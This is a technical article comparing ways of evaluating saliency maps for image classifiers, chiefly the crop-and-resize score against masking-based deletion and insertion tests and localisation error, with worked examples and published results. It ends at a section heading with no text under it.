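# Crop-and-resize evaluation of saliency methods, and how its rankings compare with masking-based rankings

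## Attribution maps and how they are tested

An attribution map, or saliency map, assigns a score to each pixel or region of an image. The scores are meant to show how much each part of the image contributed to an image classifier's output for one class, and people usually view the map as a heatmap. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) mentions maps that helped to locate tumours in breast X-rays and maps that exposed biases in object classifiers.

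Dozens of methods for producing such maps, called attribution methods, now exist, and their maps differ a good deal. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) applied a range of methods to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and correlated the maps pixel by pixel. The average correlation was 0.48 for the classifier ResNet-50 and 0.22 for the classifier ConvNeXt-tiny. Anyone choosing a method therefore wants a test of faithfulness, which is the degree to which a map reflects what the classifier used, whether or not people find the map sensible.

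Masking tests overwrite pixels in the order given by the attribution map and measure the change in the classifier's output. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) proposed the crop-and-resize test, which cuts out the smallest rectangle containing the marked region, enlarges it to the classifier's input size and measures the probability the classifier then gives the class. A smaller rectangle and a higher probability both lower the crop score, and lower scores are better. If both tests rank attribution methods in the same order, either ranking deserves some trust. Different rankings would mean either that "faithful" covers more than one property or that one of the tests measures something else.

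### Class scores and maps

A classifier takes an image of fixed size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. Standard ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 classes. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores S into probabilities that sum to one:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σₖ exp(S(k)), with the sum running over all classes k.

A class's softmax probability depends on the raw scores (logits) of all the classes. With three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the second score rises to 5, the first class's probability drops to about 0.50, although its own score has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores for this reason. Among tests of attribution maps, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) records the probability and *Evaluating Feature Attribution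 Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) records the logit, so two tests with the same name may measure different outputs.

Gevaert and colleagues define an attribution method as a function that takes a classifier, an image and a class and returns one number per input value. The resulting map describes how that classifier treats that image for that class. It does not necessarily show which pixels hold useful information, because a classifier can use only a fraction of the informative pixels or rely on pixels that ought to be irrelevant.

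Nobody has the true map for an ordinary trained classifier, because a pixel's contribution is undefined until someone decides what value the pixel might have had instead. Even a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, has this problem. One candidate for its true map is the set of weights. But the weights are the same for every image, so they don't show which regions of a particular image mattered, as Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Another candidate is each weight multiplied by its pixel's value. This product varies with the image, but it implicitly compares every pixel with zero, so a pixel whose value is zero gets no credit however large its weight.

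In a deep network, features interact. An ear may affect the output only if the whiskers beside it are visible, and then there is no single way to split the credit between them. Training does not settle the split either, because the network learns only from image labels, which do not specify which pixels it should use. Every test of an ordinary classifier's maps is therefore indirect, because there is no known correct map to compare them with.

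### The methods that the experiments compare

Several methods use the network's internals. The gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and, for a colour image, keeps the largest magnitude across the colour channels. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced Excitation Backprop, which starts with the class's output unit and passes probability down layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their activation times their weight, leaving out negative weights. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class", which removes regions common to both.

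Class activation mapping (CAM) uses a convolutional network's feature maps, which are coarse grids of activations that each respond to some visual pattern. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, weight each of the last layer's feature maps by its connection to the class, add them up, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. CAM requires a network that averages each feature map just before its output layer. Grad-CAM removes this requirement by using gradients to compute the weights. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map, adds up the maps weighted by these averages, and keeps only the positive part (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Both methods give blurry results because the feature maps may be only 7 or 14 cells across.

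The remaining methods change the image and measure the effect on the classifier's output. Sliding-patch occlusion, which *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) credits to Zeiler and Fergus, moves a grey square across the image and records the class probability at each position. LIME divides the image into superpixels (small patches of similar colour), hides random sets of them, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses, and uses the model's coefficients as the map. Meaningful Perturbation, Fong and Vedaldi's method, uses gradient descent to search for the smallest area that must be blurred to lower the class probability. RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' method, runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image (8,000 for ResNet-50) and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the classifier gives for that copy.

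The methods in this last group resemble the masking tests. Fong and Vedaldi choose a mask that suppresses the class score, then use that suppression as evidence that their masks are better than other maps. The comparison is legitimate, but a method that produces its maps by masking plausibly has an advantage in a masking test.

### The object and the evidence

Dabkowski and Gal describe a data set in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the animal. If one attribution method explained such a classifier's decision by marking the bear and another by marking the snow, people would prefer the first map, even though the second is the faithful one.

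A map that marks the object people see may not mark what the classifier used, and the reverse is also true. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road was part of the reason for the label "car", comparing the map with a human-drawn box around the car will penalize a map that correctly includes the road. Nieradzik and colleagues object to scoring maps against hand-drawn object outlines for the same reason. The outlines record where a classifier should get its evidence, but a map should also show when the classifier gets its evidence elsewhere.

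How much this matters depends on the images. Bansal and colleagues accept agreement with human boxes as a reasonable approximation on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly centre on one object. That seems a fair working assumption on average, but it is unreliable in cases like the polar bear, where someone would most want a map.

Dabkowski and Gal define what the classifier used more precisely, in two ways. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In their example, a photograph of several seals, a small piece of one seal's face with whiskers is sufficient to give "seal" a probability above 90 per cent, though a person would struggle to recognise the animal from it. The destroying region is much larger because it must include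 all the seals.

The region sufficient for a classification differs from the region that must be removed to destroy it whenever the evidence is redundant. If an image shows two seals and either is enough for the classifier, one seal is sufficient, but both must be removed to destroy the classification. If the classifier instead needed a face and a flipper together, the sufficient region would contain both, and removing either would destroy the classification. For the snow classifier, a patch of snow might be sufficient, while nearly all the snow would have to be removed to destroy the classification.

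Fong and Vedaldi had formulated similar ideas as two optimisation problems. Let m be a mask equal to 1 where the image stays intact and 0 where it is fully perturbed, and let f(m) be the class probability for the resulting image. Their deletion game minimises λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(m), which penalises both the amount removed and the remaining class probability. Their preservation game minimises λ‖m‖₁ − f(m), which penalises the amount kept and rewards the class probability. The constant λ sets the weight of the area term relative to the class probability. Like the preservation game, crop-and-resize tests whether the retained region is sufficient for the classification.

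### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues turned the two ideas into tests that work for any map. Deletion records the class probability for the intact image, then overwrites pixels with a constant value in batches, from highest to lowest attribution, and records the probability after each batch until the whole image is overwritten. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low area is good because it means the probability fell early, so the highest-ranked pixels included ones the classifier needed. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. Here a high area is good because it means the probability recovered after only a few pixels were restored.

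In a made-up example, an image has four equal patches, which the map ranks A, B, C, D from most to least relevant. The table gives the class probability as patches are removed, first in the map's order and then in reverse.

| Patches removed | Visible, A removed first | Probability | Visible, D removed first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A B C D | 0.9 | A B C D | 0.9 |
| 1 | B C D | 0.5 | A B C | 0.9 |
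| 2 | C D | 0.2 | A B | 0.8 |
| 3 | D | 0.1 | A | 0.6 |
| 4 | none | 0.0 | none | 0.0 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image. With the points joined by straight lines, the area under the curve for removal starting from A is 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05), or about 0.31, which is the deletion score. For removal starting from D, the area is 0.25 × (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.30), or about 0.69.

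Insertion requires no new measurements. Adding A, B, C and D in that order to an empty image produces "none", "A", "A B", "A B C" and "A B C D", which are the images in the right half of the table, read from bottom to top. The area is again 0.69. Removing the least relevant pixels first is therefore the same test as inserting the most relevant pixels first. Gevaert and colleagues state the general rule that, with d pixels in all, inserting the k most important ones gives the same image as removing the d − k least important ones. (They average the outputs instead of joining points, and their two sums differ in one end term, which is negligible at 50,176 pixels.) By the same reasoning, inserting the least relevant pixels first is the same as ordinary deletion, so the four tests reduce to two.

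Removing the least relevant pixels first is equivalent to inserting the most relevant first only if the test steps through every pixel and uses the same fill, the content that replaces a masked pixel, in both directions. Gevaert and colleagues stop deletion once 15 per cent of the pixels are gone, because the more an image is masked, the less it resembles the classifier's training images. With this cap, removing the least relevant pixels tests images that are 85 to 100 per cent intact, while inserting the most relevant tests images that are 0 to 15 per cent complete. These ranges are opposite ends of one curve, and a method can do well at one end and badly at the other. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant colour but insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, so removing the lowest-ranked pixels first with their deletion fill would not reproduce their insertion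 scores.

Deletion and insertion also favour maps of different shapes. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduces another attribution method, reports that sharper versions of its maps do better on deletion and more spread-out versions do better on insertion, where the extra area brings in secondary evidence. The paper argues for deletion on the ground that it tests the classifier near the original image, whereas insertion begins from an arbitrary blank one. That argument applies only to the early part of the curve, because a deletion run carried to the end also finishes on a blank image.

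The scores can be close. On ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues report deletion areas of 0.1076 for RISE, 0.1217 for LIME, 0.1232 for Grad-CAM and 0.1421 for the sliding patch. The insertion areas, in the same order, are 0.7267, 0.6940, 0.6766 and 0.6618. LIME ranks above Grad-CAM on deletion by 0.0015, and Petsiuk and colleagues give a spread over repeated runs only for RISE.

### Localisation error and rank correlation

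The usual test of agreement with people compares a box drawn from the map with a box that a human annotator drew around the object. Dabkowski and Gal take the map for the correct class, keep every pixel with an attribution above 0.5, and draw the tightest box that contains all of them. They then compute the intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The localisation succeeds only if this ratio exceeds 0.5 for at least one human-drawn box, and the localisation error is the share of images that fail. A box of exactly the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width or more.

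For the snow classifier, suppose the bear's box fills a quarter of the picture and the snow reaches all four edges. The box around a map of the snow is then the whole image, so the ratio is 0.25 and the map fails even though it is faithful. A map can also fail by covering too little. Zhou and colleagues show CAM maps for "hen" and for "briard", a breed of dog, that concentrate on the animal's head, which may be enough to classify the image but much less than the annotator outlined.

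The rule for drawing the box also matters. Zhou and colleagues set their threshold at 20 per cent of the map's maximum and box only the largest connected piece, so a stray bright spot in a corner does not affect the box. If the box had to enclose everything above the threshold, the same spot would stretch it across the picture. Simonyan and colleagues use colour to extend the marked region over the rest of the object, because a map may cover only the object's most distinctive part. This improves the box, but the box then reflects the colour segmentation as well as the map.

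To compare two tests, researchers rank the methods by each and correlate the rankings. Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw scores. Without ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and dᵢ is the difference between method i's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Kendall's tau runs over the same range but counts pairs: the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

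For example, Petsiuk and colleagues report results on the pointing game, a simpler relative of localisation from Zhang and colleagues in which a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the human-drawn box. Five methods have results for both VGG16 and ResNet-50 on the PASCAL VOC photographs. Between the two classifiers, the top two methods swap places, as do the bottom two. Four methods thus shift by one rank each, the squared differences sum to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Tau is 0.6, with eight pairs in agreement and two reversed. On ResNet-50, contrastive Excitation Backprop scores 89.2 per cent and RISE 88.94 per cent, but RISE alone varies by 0.61 points between runs. A swap within the noise, like this one, lowers both coefficients as much as a swap across a wide gap.

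A rank correlation between two tests can be high by chance when few methods are compared. In Petsiuk and colleagues' main comparison, deletion and insertion rank the four methods identically on both classifiers, so rho is 1 each time. But four methods have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated tests would match perfectly about one time in 24.

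## The original crop-and-resize test on ImageNet, 2017

Masking an image means replacing the hidden pixels with something else, and the classifier responds to the replacement as well as to the missing content. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of painting part of a picture plain green. The classifier may treat the green as grass, which raises the probability of "giraffe" and other classes whose photographs often include grass. They call this introduced evidence and devised the crop-and-resize test to reduce it.

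### Why they cropped

The simplest kind of masking multiplies each pixel by its mask value. Values between 0 and 1 dim the pixel, so a mask can add a faint pattern to the image. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet stops the classifier from recognising the cat. Researchers call such patterns adversarial artefacts. A search for the mask that most lowers the class probability may well find one, and the mask then has little to do with where the cat is.

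Fong and Vedaldi ran into the same problem. One of their masks suppressed the classifier's output by adding swirls along the rim of a cup. Another put sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting the pole.

Several measures can reduce the artefacts that masking creates. Filling the masked area with a blurred copy of the image makes fine patterns harder to build, but blur leaves much of the evidence intact in mostly smooth scenes such as seashores and mountains. Using a random colour with added noise makes the filled area less predictable. Penalising rough masks, or enlarging coarse ones, removes fine detail from the mask. Dabkowski and Gal concede that artefacts can occur even with all these measures.

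A crop is defined by two opposite corners, so it cannot encode a fine pattern as a mask can. A 224 by 224 image has about 635 million possible crops, compared with 2 to the power of 50,176 possible on-off masks. Cropping also removes the outline of the mask, which can itself affect the classification. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. They mention cropping to a tight box as one way of removing pixels, though they did not use it for deletion or insertion.

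Dabkowski and Gal also count cropping among the operations that introduce new evidence. They defend it only on the grounds that it keeps adversarial artefacts out of the preserved region.

### The steps and the score

Dabkowski and Gal first turn the saliency map into a region by applying a threshold, which they set at 0.5 for their own maps, as in their localisation test. They then cut out a rectangle that contains the entire region and enlarge it to a square without preserving its proportions. If the crop is 60 pixels wide and 180 high, the classifier receives an image whose contents are three times too wide for their height.

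Dabkowski and Gal defend the stretching by saying that it seems to work well in practice. An anonymous conference reviewer of their paper objected to the changed proportions and to the heavy enlargement of small crops, since a classifier has to learn to cope with changes of scale.

The crop score is

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

where a is the crop's share of the image area, p is the class probability on the crop, and the logarithms are natural. Above the 0.05 floor this equals log(a/p), so only the ratio of area to probability matters. Lower scores are better.

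| Area a | Probability p | log(max(a, 0.05)) | −log(p) | Crop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | −1.20 | 0.22 | −0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | −2.30 | 1.61 | −0.69 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | −3.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | −3.00 | 4.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.0001 | −1.20 | 9.21 | 8.01 |

Halving the area lowers the score by log 2, or 0.69, and so does doubling the probability. This trade-off is the same everywhere above the floor, so a small area can make up for a low probability. Dabkowski and Gal describe the score as almost a direct translation of the smallest sufficient region, which by their definition must allow a confident classification. The score differs most from that definition in not requiring confidence. A crop covering a tenth of the image, to which the classifier gives a probability of only 0.2, scores −0.69. This is better than the score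 of 0 for a whole image that the classifier recognises with certainty.

The floor prevents more extreme cases. A crop of 10 by 10 pixels covers about 0.2 per cent of the image. If the classifier gave it a probability of 0.01, its score without the floor would be −6.22 + 4.61 = −1.61, better than that of a crop covering 30 per cent of the image with a probability of 0.8. With the floor, its score is +1.61. However, the floor also means that shrinking a crop below 5 per cent of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels, does not in itself improve the score. If the probabilities are equal, a map that marks only a bird 20 pixels across scores the same as one that marks a 50-pixel square around it.

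The lowest possible score is therefore −3.00, but there is no upper limit. The last row of the table is a crop that the classifier gets badly wrong. If 99 images score −0.98 and one scores 8.01, the mean is −0.89 instead of −0.98. A few failures can shift a method's average by as much as the published differences between methods.

Dabkowski and Gal also interpret the score using information theory, in which an event of probability q carries −log(q) units of information when it happens, so rarer events carry more. The score is the information in an event of probability p minus the information in an event of probability a, such as a point dropped at random on the image landing inside the crop. With a = 0.30 and p = 0.8, the class carries 0.22 units and the landing carries 1.20, so the score is −0.98.

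They describe the score as the concentration of information in the crop. A score of zero means that p equals a. If the classifier was certain of the class on the whole image, a crop with 30 per cent of the area and a score of zero has kept 30 per cent of the probability, and a negative score means that the crop has kept a larger share of the probability than of the area. This interpretation is a helpful intuition but shouldn't be relied on heavily, because relative entropy, the standard measure for comparing two probability distributions, averages over both outcomes of an event, whereas the crop score uses only one.

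### Results with GoogLeNet

Dabkowski and Gal applied the test to three attribution methods, all with the classifier GoogLeNet. Two were the gradient method and Excitation Backprop. The third was their own masking model, a neural network that takes an image and a class and produces a mask in a single pass. They trained it on 250,000 ImageNet images to minimise

λ₁·TV(M) + λ₂·AV(M) − log f(kept) + λ₃·f(removed)^λ₄.

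M is the mask, TV(M) measures its roughness, and AV(M) is its average value. The function f gives the class probability, first for the image with only the marked region kept and then with that region removed. The λs are constants chosen in advance. During training, the fill for removed pixels switched at random between a blurred copy of the image and a random colour with noise, so that the model could not adapt to one kind of fill.

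The test also included three baselines that need no attribution map: the human-drawn object boxes, a centred box covering half the image, and the whole image. If an image has several human-drawn boxes, its score for that baseline is the average of the boxes' crop scores.

| Source of the box | Localisation error (%) | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-drawn boxes | 0.0 | 0.284 |
| Masking model | 36.9 | 0.318 |
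| Excitation Backprop | 39.0 | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7 | 0.451 |
| Centre box | 46.3 | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7 | 1.366 |

Both measures rank the six rows in the same order, so Spearman's rho is 1. This is weak evidence that they agree about attribution methods, because only three of the rows are attribution methods, and two unrelated tests would rank three methods identically one time in six. The human-drawn boxes have zero localisation error by construction. The two measures also have an input in common, since each depends on the map only through a box.

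For the whole image, the area a is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the score of 1.366 is GoogLeNet's average −log(p), or cross-entropy loss. For the centre box, log(0.5) is −0.693, so without the area term, its cross-entropy is 0.645 + 0.693 = 1.338. Of the centre box's 0.721 improvement over the whole image, 0.693 comes from the smaller area and 0.028 from better recognition.

The centre box, which is fixed regardless of the image, gets more than two thirds of the way from the whole image's score to the masking model's, because ImageNet photographs tend to have a large object in the middle. The whole-image box succeeds at localisation only when an object's box fills more than half the picture, which happens in about 40 per cent of images. The proper benchmark for an attribution method is therefore the centre box, which the gradient method beats by 0.194, Excitation Backprop by 0.230 and the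 masking model by 0.327.

Dabkowski and Gal expected a good classifier paired with a good attribution method to score below zero, yet every entry in their table is positive, including the one for human-drawn boxes. This is probably because the score has no upper limit. When GoogLeNet misclassifies an image badly, the score is large whichever box is used, which raises the average. The average score therefore depends heavily on the classifier, and only differences between methods on the same classifier are informative about the maps.

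The masking model scores within 0.034 of the human-drawn boxes, which Dabkowski and Gal take as support for their claim that its boxes are about as interpretable as the human ones. That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the localisation column shows that on 36.9 per cent of the images the model's box overlaps every human box by half or less. The similar scores mean that GoogLeNet recognises the contents of the two sets of boxes about equally well for their size. Evidently a box can fit the object quite poorly and still make a good crop, at least on average.

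There is also reason to discount the masking model's first place, because it was trained for nearly the same goal that the crop score measures. Its training objective contains −log f(kept) and a penalty on mask size, and the crop score is a −log(p) term plus a penalty on crop size, although training used filled images and the test uses crops. The gradient method and Excitation Backprop had no such training. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) reports a similar result for its own masking models. The one trained only to keep the image recognisable did best on the crop score, which the paper attributes to the similarity of the two objectives.

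The reviewer of Dabkowski and Gal's paper also questioned whether the maps describe the classifier or the masking network. The masking model for GoogLeNet processes each image with the fixed layers of a different classifier, ResNet-50, which had already been trained to recognise ImageNet objects. At first it marked the dominant object whatever class was requested. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by giving it a false class 30 per cent of the time and penalising any region it then marked. They also trained a version from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, and found its masks clear, so the method doesn't need a pretrained network. But they reported no crop scores for that experiment, and clear masks are not necessarily faithful to the classifier.

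The order of the other two methods is fragile for a different reason. Their localisation errors come from Fong and Vedaldi, who tried three ways of setting the threshold and tuned each on held-out images. The errors of 41.7 for the gradient method and 39.0 for Excitation Backprop were obtained with thresholds of 5 times and 1.5 times the map's mean. With a fixed threshold on maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the errors were 46.0 and 46.1, which narrowly reverses the order. The crop box also depends on the threshold, but Dabkowski and Gal do not say which thresholds produced the two methods' crop scores, which differ by 0.036.

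The paper reports localisation errors but no crop scores for five more methods, including CAM and Fong and Vedaldi's Meaningful Perturbation. A second reviewer asked for the missing crop score of one of them, a method that searches for the network activations worth keeping. Its localisation error of 38.7 was slightly better than Excitation Backprop's. Dabkowski and Gal also didn't rank the methods with a masking test. Their experiment compares cropping with localisation, so working out whether cropping agrees with masking has to start with how the two tests work.

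### What a crop measures that a deletion curve does not

A crop tests only whether the marked region is sufficient, so it can't show whether the classifier could still recognize the object without that region. In the photograph of two seals, if each seal fills a tenth of the image, a box around both fills 60 per cent, and the classifier gives "seal" 0.90 for one animal and 0.95 for both, then a map of one seal scores better, at log(0.10/0.90) = −2.20, than a map of both, at log(0.60/0.95) = −0.46. Deletion reverses this ranking because, after the seal marked by the first map is removed, the other still supports the class, and the probability stays high until deletion reaches the second seal's low-ranked pixels.

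Fong and Vedaldi ran a test that is nearly the reverse of cropping. They thresholded each map at a series of levels, drew the tightest box around what remained, and blurred the inside of the box. For each map they looked for the smallest box that suppressed the class probability by 80, 90, 95 or 99 per cent. Meaningful Perturbation needed the smallest boxes on average, as one might expect of a method that searches for small regions to blur, but its localisation error of 43.1 per cent was worse than the gradient method's. Evidently, a box that suppresses the class probability when blurred does not always fit the object, and neither that box nor one that fits the object is necessarily the best crop.

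Another difference is that the crop includes background along with the marked region. A disc fills 79 per cent of the tightest square around it, but a band 10 pixels wide along the diagonal of a square 100 pixels wide fills only about 14 per cent, so about six sevenths of that crop is unmarked. If the unmarked pixels help the classifier, they raise the map's score.

This can make the test rank an unfaithful map above a faithful one. In the snow classifier example, the bear's box fills a quarter of the image and the snow's box fills all of it. A map that marks the bear is unfaithful, but its crop still has snow in the corners. If that snow is enough for a probability of 0.9, the map scores log(0.25/0.9) = −1.28. The faithful map marks the snow, so its crop is the whole image, and even at a probability of 0.95 it scores 0.05, which is much worse. Deletion would probably rank the two maps correctly,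 because blacking out the bear leaves the snow, so the probability stays high.

The tests also use different information from the map. Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order in which the map ranks the pixels. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) shows this by stretching one map's values to different degrees without changing their order. Some of the four resulting maps look diffuse and others sharply focused, but all have identical deletion and insertion scores. The crop score depends on which pixels have values above a fixed threshold, but not on the order of those pixels. Shuffling the values among them would leave the region, the box and the crop score unchanged, but could make the deletion score much worse.

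The threshold is easy to exploit. Suppose a map has a single round, bell-shaped hot spot that peaks at 1. Squaring every value preserves their order, so the deletion and insertion scores don't change. But at a threshold of 0.5, the marked area halves, and the crop score improves by 0.69 if the class probability stays the same. That improvement is larger than the gap between the centre box and the masking model in the 2017 results, even though squaring adds no information about the classifier.

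A single stray pixel does more damage. Suppose a map marks a compact region whose box is 60 by 60 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 7.2 per cent of the area. If one more pixel passes the threshold, 120 pixels to the right of the box and 120 below it, the rectangle grows to 180 by 180, or 64.6 per cent, because it has to contain the entire region. The area is nine times as large, so at equal p the score worsens by log 9, or 2.2. With p = 0.8, it goes from −2.41 to −0.21. Better recognition of the larger crop could offset this only if the probability rose ninefold, which is impossible when it already exceeds 0.11.

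In a deletion run, the same pixel is one of 50,176. Moving it up the order shifts other pixels by at most one place, so each partly deleted image differs from its counterpart in the original run in at most two pixels. The deletion curve is almost unchanged unless the classifier happens to be unusually sensitive to those pixels.

The loss of 2.2 is about twice the difference between the scores for the whole image and the human-drawn boxes in the 2017 results. If a method's maps had such a pixel in one image out of twenty, its average would worsen by 0.11, enough to erase the masking model's lead over Excitation Backprop. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) later changed the rule so that the box encloses only the largest connected piece of the above-average region, and Phang and colleagues compute the crop score from boxes drawn the same way.

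These differences suggest that, under Dabkowski and Gal's rule, the crop score should favour maps with one compact, clean-edged region that covers sufficient evidence. How well the map orders the pixels within that region should hardly matter. Trained masks fit this description, as do coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's if the threshold is high enough. Scattered maps should do badly even when their highest-ranked pixels are the right ones. Fong and Vedaldi show that gradient maps often respond strongly in parts of the image with no apparent relevance, and the gradient method did come last of the three in 2017.

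A map should score well on deletion if it orders the important pixels well and covers all the redundant evidence early, and it matters little whether those pixels are scattered. Insertion, like cropping, builds up a sufficient set of pixels, so it should agree with the crop score better than deletion does. RISE came first on both deletion and insertion in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison, but they also show maps in which it finds the important features and leaves noise in the background. If that noise passes the threshold, RISE should rank lower on the crop score.

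### A dog's face or the whole dog

Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, object that the crop score penalises a map of an entire dog relative to a map of its face, because the face is enough for the classification. For example, if the dog fills 40 per cent of the image and gets a probability of 0.95, its score is −0.87. If the face fills 10 per cent and gets 0.7, its score is −1.95, which is better because lower scores are better. The face would still score better at any probability above 0.24.

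As an alternative, Mokuwe and colleagues propose a saliency ratio, the sum of the attributions inside the human-drawn object box divided by the sum over the whole image:

r = (attribution inside the object box) / (total attribution).

The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The paper uses it to compare six methods on 500 ImageNet images with the classifier VGG16. The paper's own method covers parts of the image with grey squares, choosing each square's position and size based on earlier trials. It did better than exhaustively sliding a square across the image and better than Meaningful Perturbation, and about as well as methods that use gradients.

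The ratio doesn't fully answer their objection. It removes the penalty for marking the whole dog, but it doesn't penalise maps that mark too little. A map has a ratio of 1 whether it marks the whole dog, only the face, or a single pixel on the tail, because all of these lie inside the dog's box. The ratio also needs a human-drawn box, so, like the localisation test, it works poorly for classifiers that rely on background.

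The crop test is meant to find a small sufficient region. If the face is enough, then a map of the face is the right answer, and someone who wants the animal's outline should measure localisation. There is some evidence that classifiers depend on faces. Fong and Vedaldi's masks singled out the face of a Pekinese, which they describe as a minimally sufficient part. In 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes, their masks marked the eyes more strongly than the feet, on average, in every class. Mokuwe and colleagues' maps also concentrate on the dog's head. But Fong and Vedaldi made their masks by blurring regions until the class probability fell. This shows that the face is necessary, or close to it, and a crop of the face would still be needed to show that it is sufficient.

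A version of the objection still holds, and it doesn't depend on what people expect a dog map to look like. In the example above, the classifier gives the face 0.7 and the whole dog 0.95, so the body contributes something. A map meant to show how much each region contributed should therefore mark the body too, more faintly than the face. Thresholding such a map either drops the body, which removes a true part of the explanation, or keeps it, which brings a larger area penalty. A map can therefore describe the classifier's evidence more completely and still get a worse crop score. The score measures how compact the sufficient evidence is, which is only part of faithfulness.

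For some classes, the sufficient region is larger than the object. Dabkowski and Gal noticed that their masks for "ski" and "bearskin" (the tall fur hat) extended beyond the object, and they suggest that GoogLeNet and similar networks could hardly recognise these classes without supporting evidence. If so, a tight crop of the skis alone would have a small area but a low probability. The crop score improves when a map includes the surroundings, provided the gain in probability outweighs the extra area, whereas the saliency ratio penalises a map for everything it includes outside the object's box.

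## Eight methods scored by localisation, deletion and cropping, 2020

Dabkowski and Gal's experiment compared cropping with localisation on three attribution methods and had no masking test. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, scored eight methods by localisation error, deletion and the crop score. They wanted to show that attribution methods work better when a generative model fills the hidden parts of an image, so they did not compare the tests with one another, but their published scores are enough to make that comparison.

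On ImageNet, cropping and localisation order the eight methods almost identically (Spearman's rho = 0.95). Cropping and deletion agree less (rho = 0.67), and every pair of methods they order differently consists of a LIME method and one that searches for a mask.

### The methods and their inpainting variants

Three of the eight are the sliding patch (SP), LIME and Meaningful Perturbation (MP). SP and LIME paint parts of the image grey, and MP blurs them. The variants whose names end in G instead fill those parts using DeepFill-v1, an inpainting network that generates content to match the surroundings. Many of the details come from an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Schonfeld and Nguyen's *Removing input features via a generative model to explain their attributions* (2019).

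SP slides a 29-by-29-pixel patch across the image in steps of 3 pixels, which gives 66 by 66 positions. SP-G inpaints the patch at each position, so a single map takes 4,356 inpainted images. LIME divides each image into about 50 superpixels and hides random sets of them. LIME-G inpaints those sets but is otherwise the same.

MP was harder to adapt because its mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can partly blur a pixel. DeepFill-v1 can only fill a pixel or leave it unchanged. In the 2019 version, Agarwal and colleagues rounded the mask to 0 or 1 before each inpainting step but still optimised the unrounded values. The resulting maps altered about 40 per cent of the image, compared with 99 per cent for MP, but the inpainter did not improve MP's results. The published version adds MP2, which makes the mask discrete and drops some of MP's adjustable settings, and MP2-G, which is MP2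 with the inpainter.

The eighth method, FIDO-CA, was introduced by Chang, Creager and colleagues in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2019). It also searches for a mask, but uses a generative model to fill the hidden pixels. Agarwal and Nguyen ran it with the preservation objective, according to the supplement to their paper *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models* (2020). It therefore looks for a small region that is enough to preserve the classification, while the MP methods look for a small region whose removal destroys it. Preservation is hard for the inpainter because it has to generate a whole background from an isolated object. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on 50 photographs of birds, the generated backgrounds contained feathers and beaks.

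The two classifiers were ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene. The test used 2,000 images from each dataset, all labelled correctly by the classifier trained on that dataset. The 2019 version also excluded images in which an object detector found more than one object, because inpainting a complex scene often fails. The test therefore probably includes few photographs like the one with several seals, where the sufficient region and the destroying region differ most.

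### How they chose the threshold

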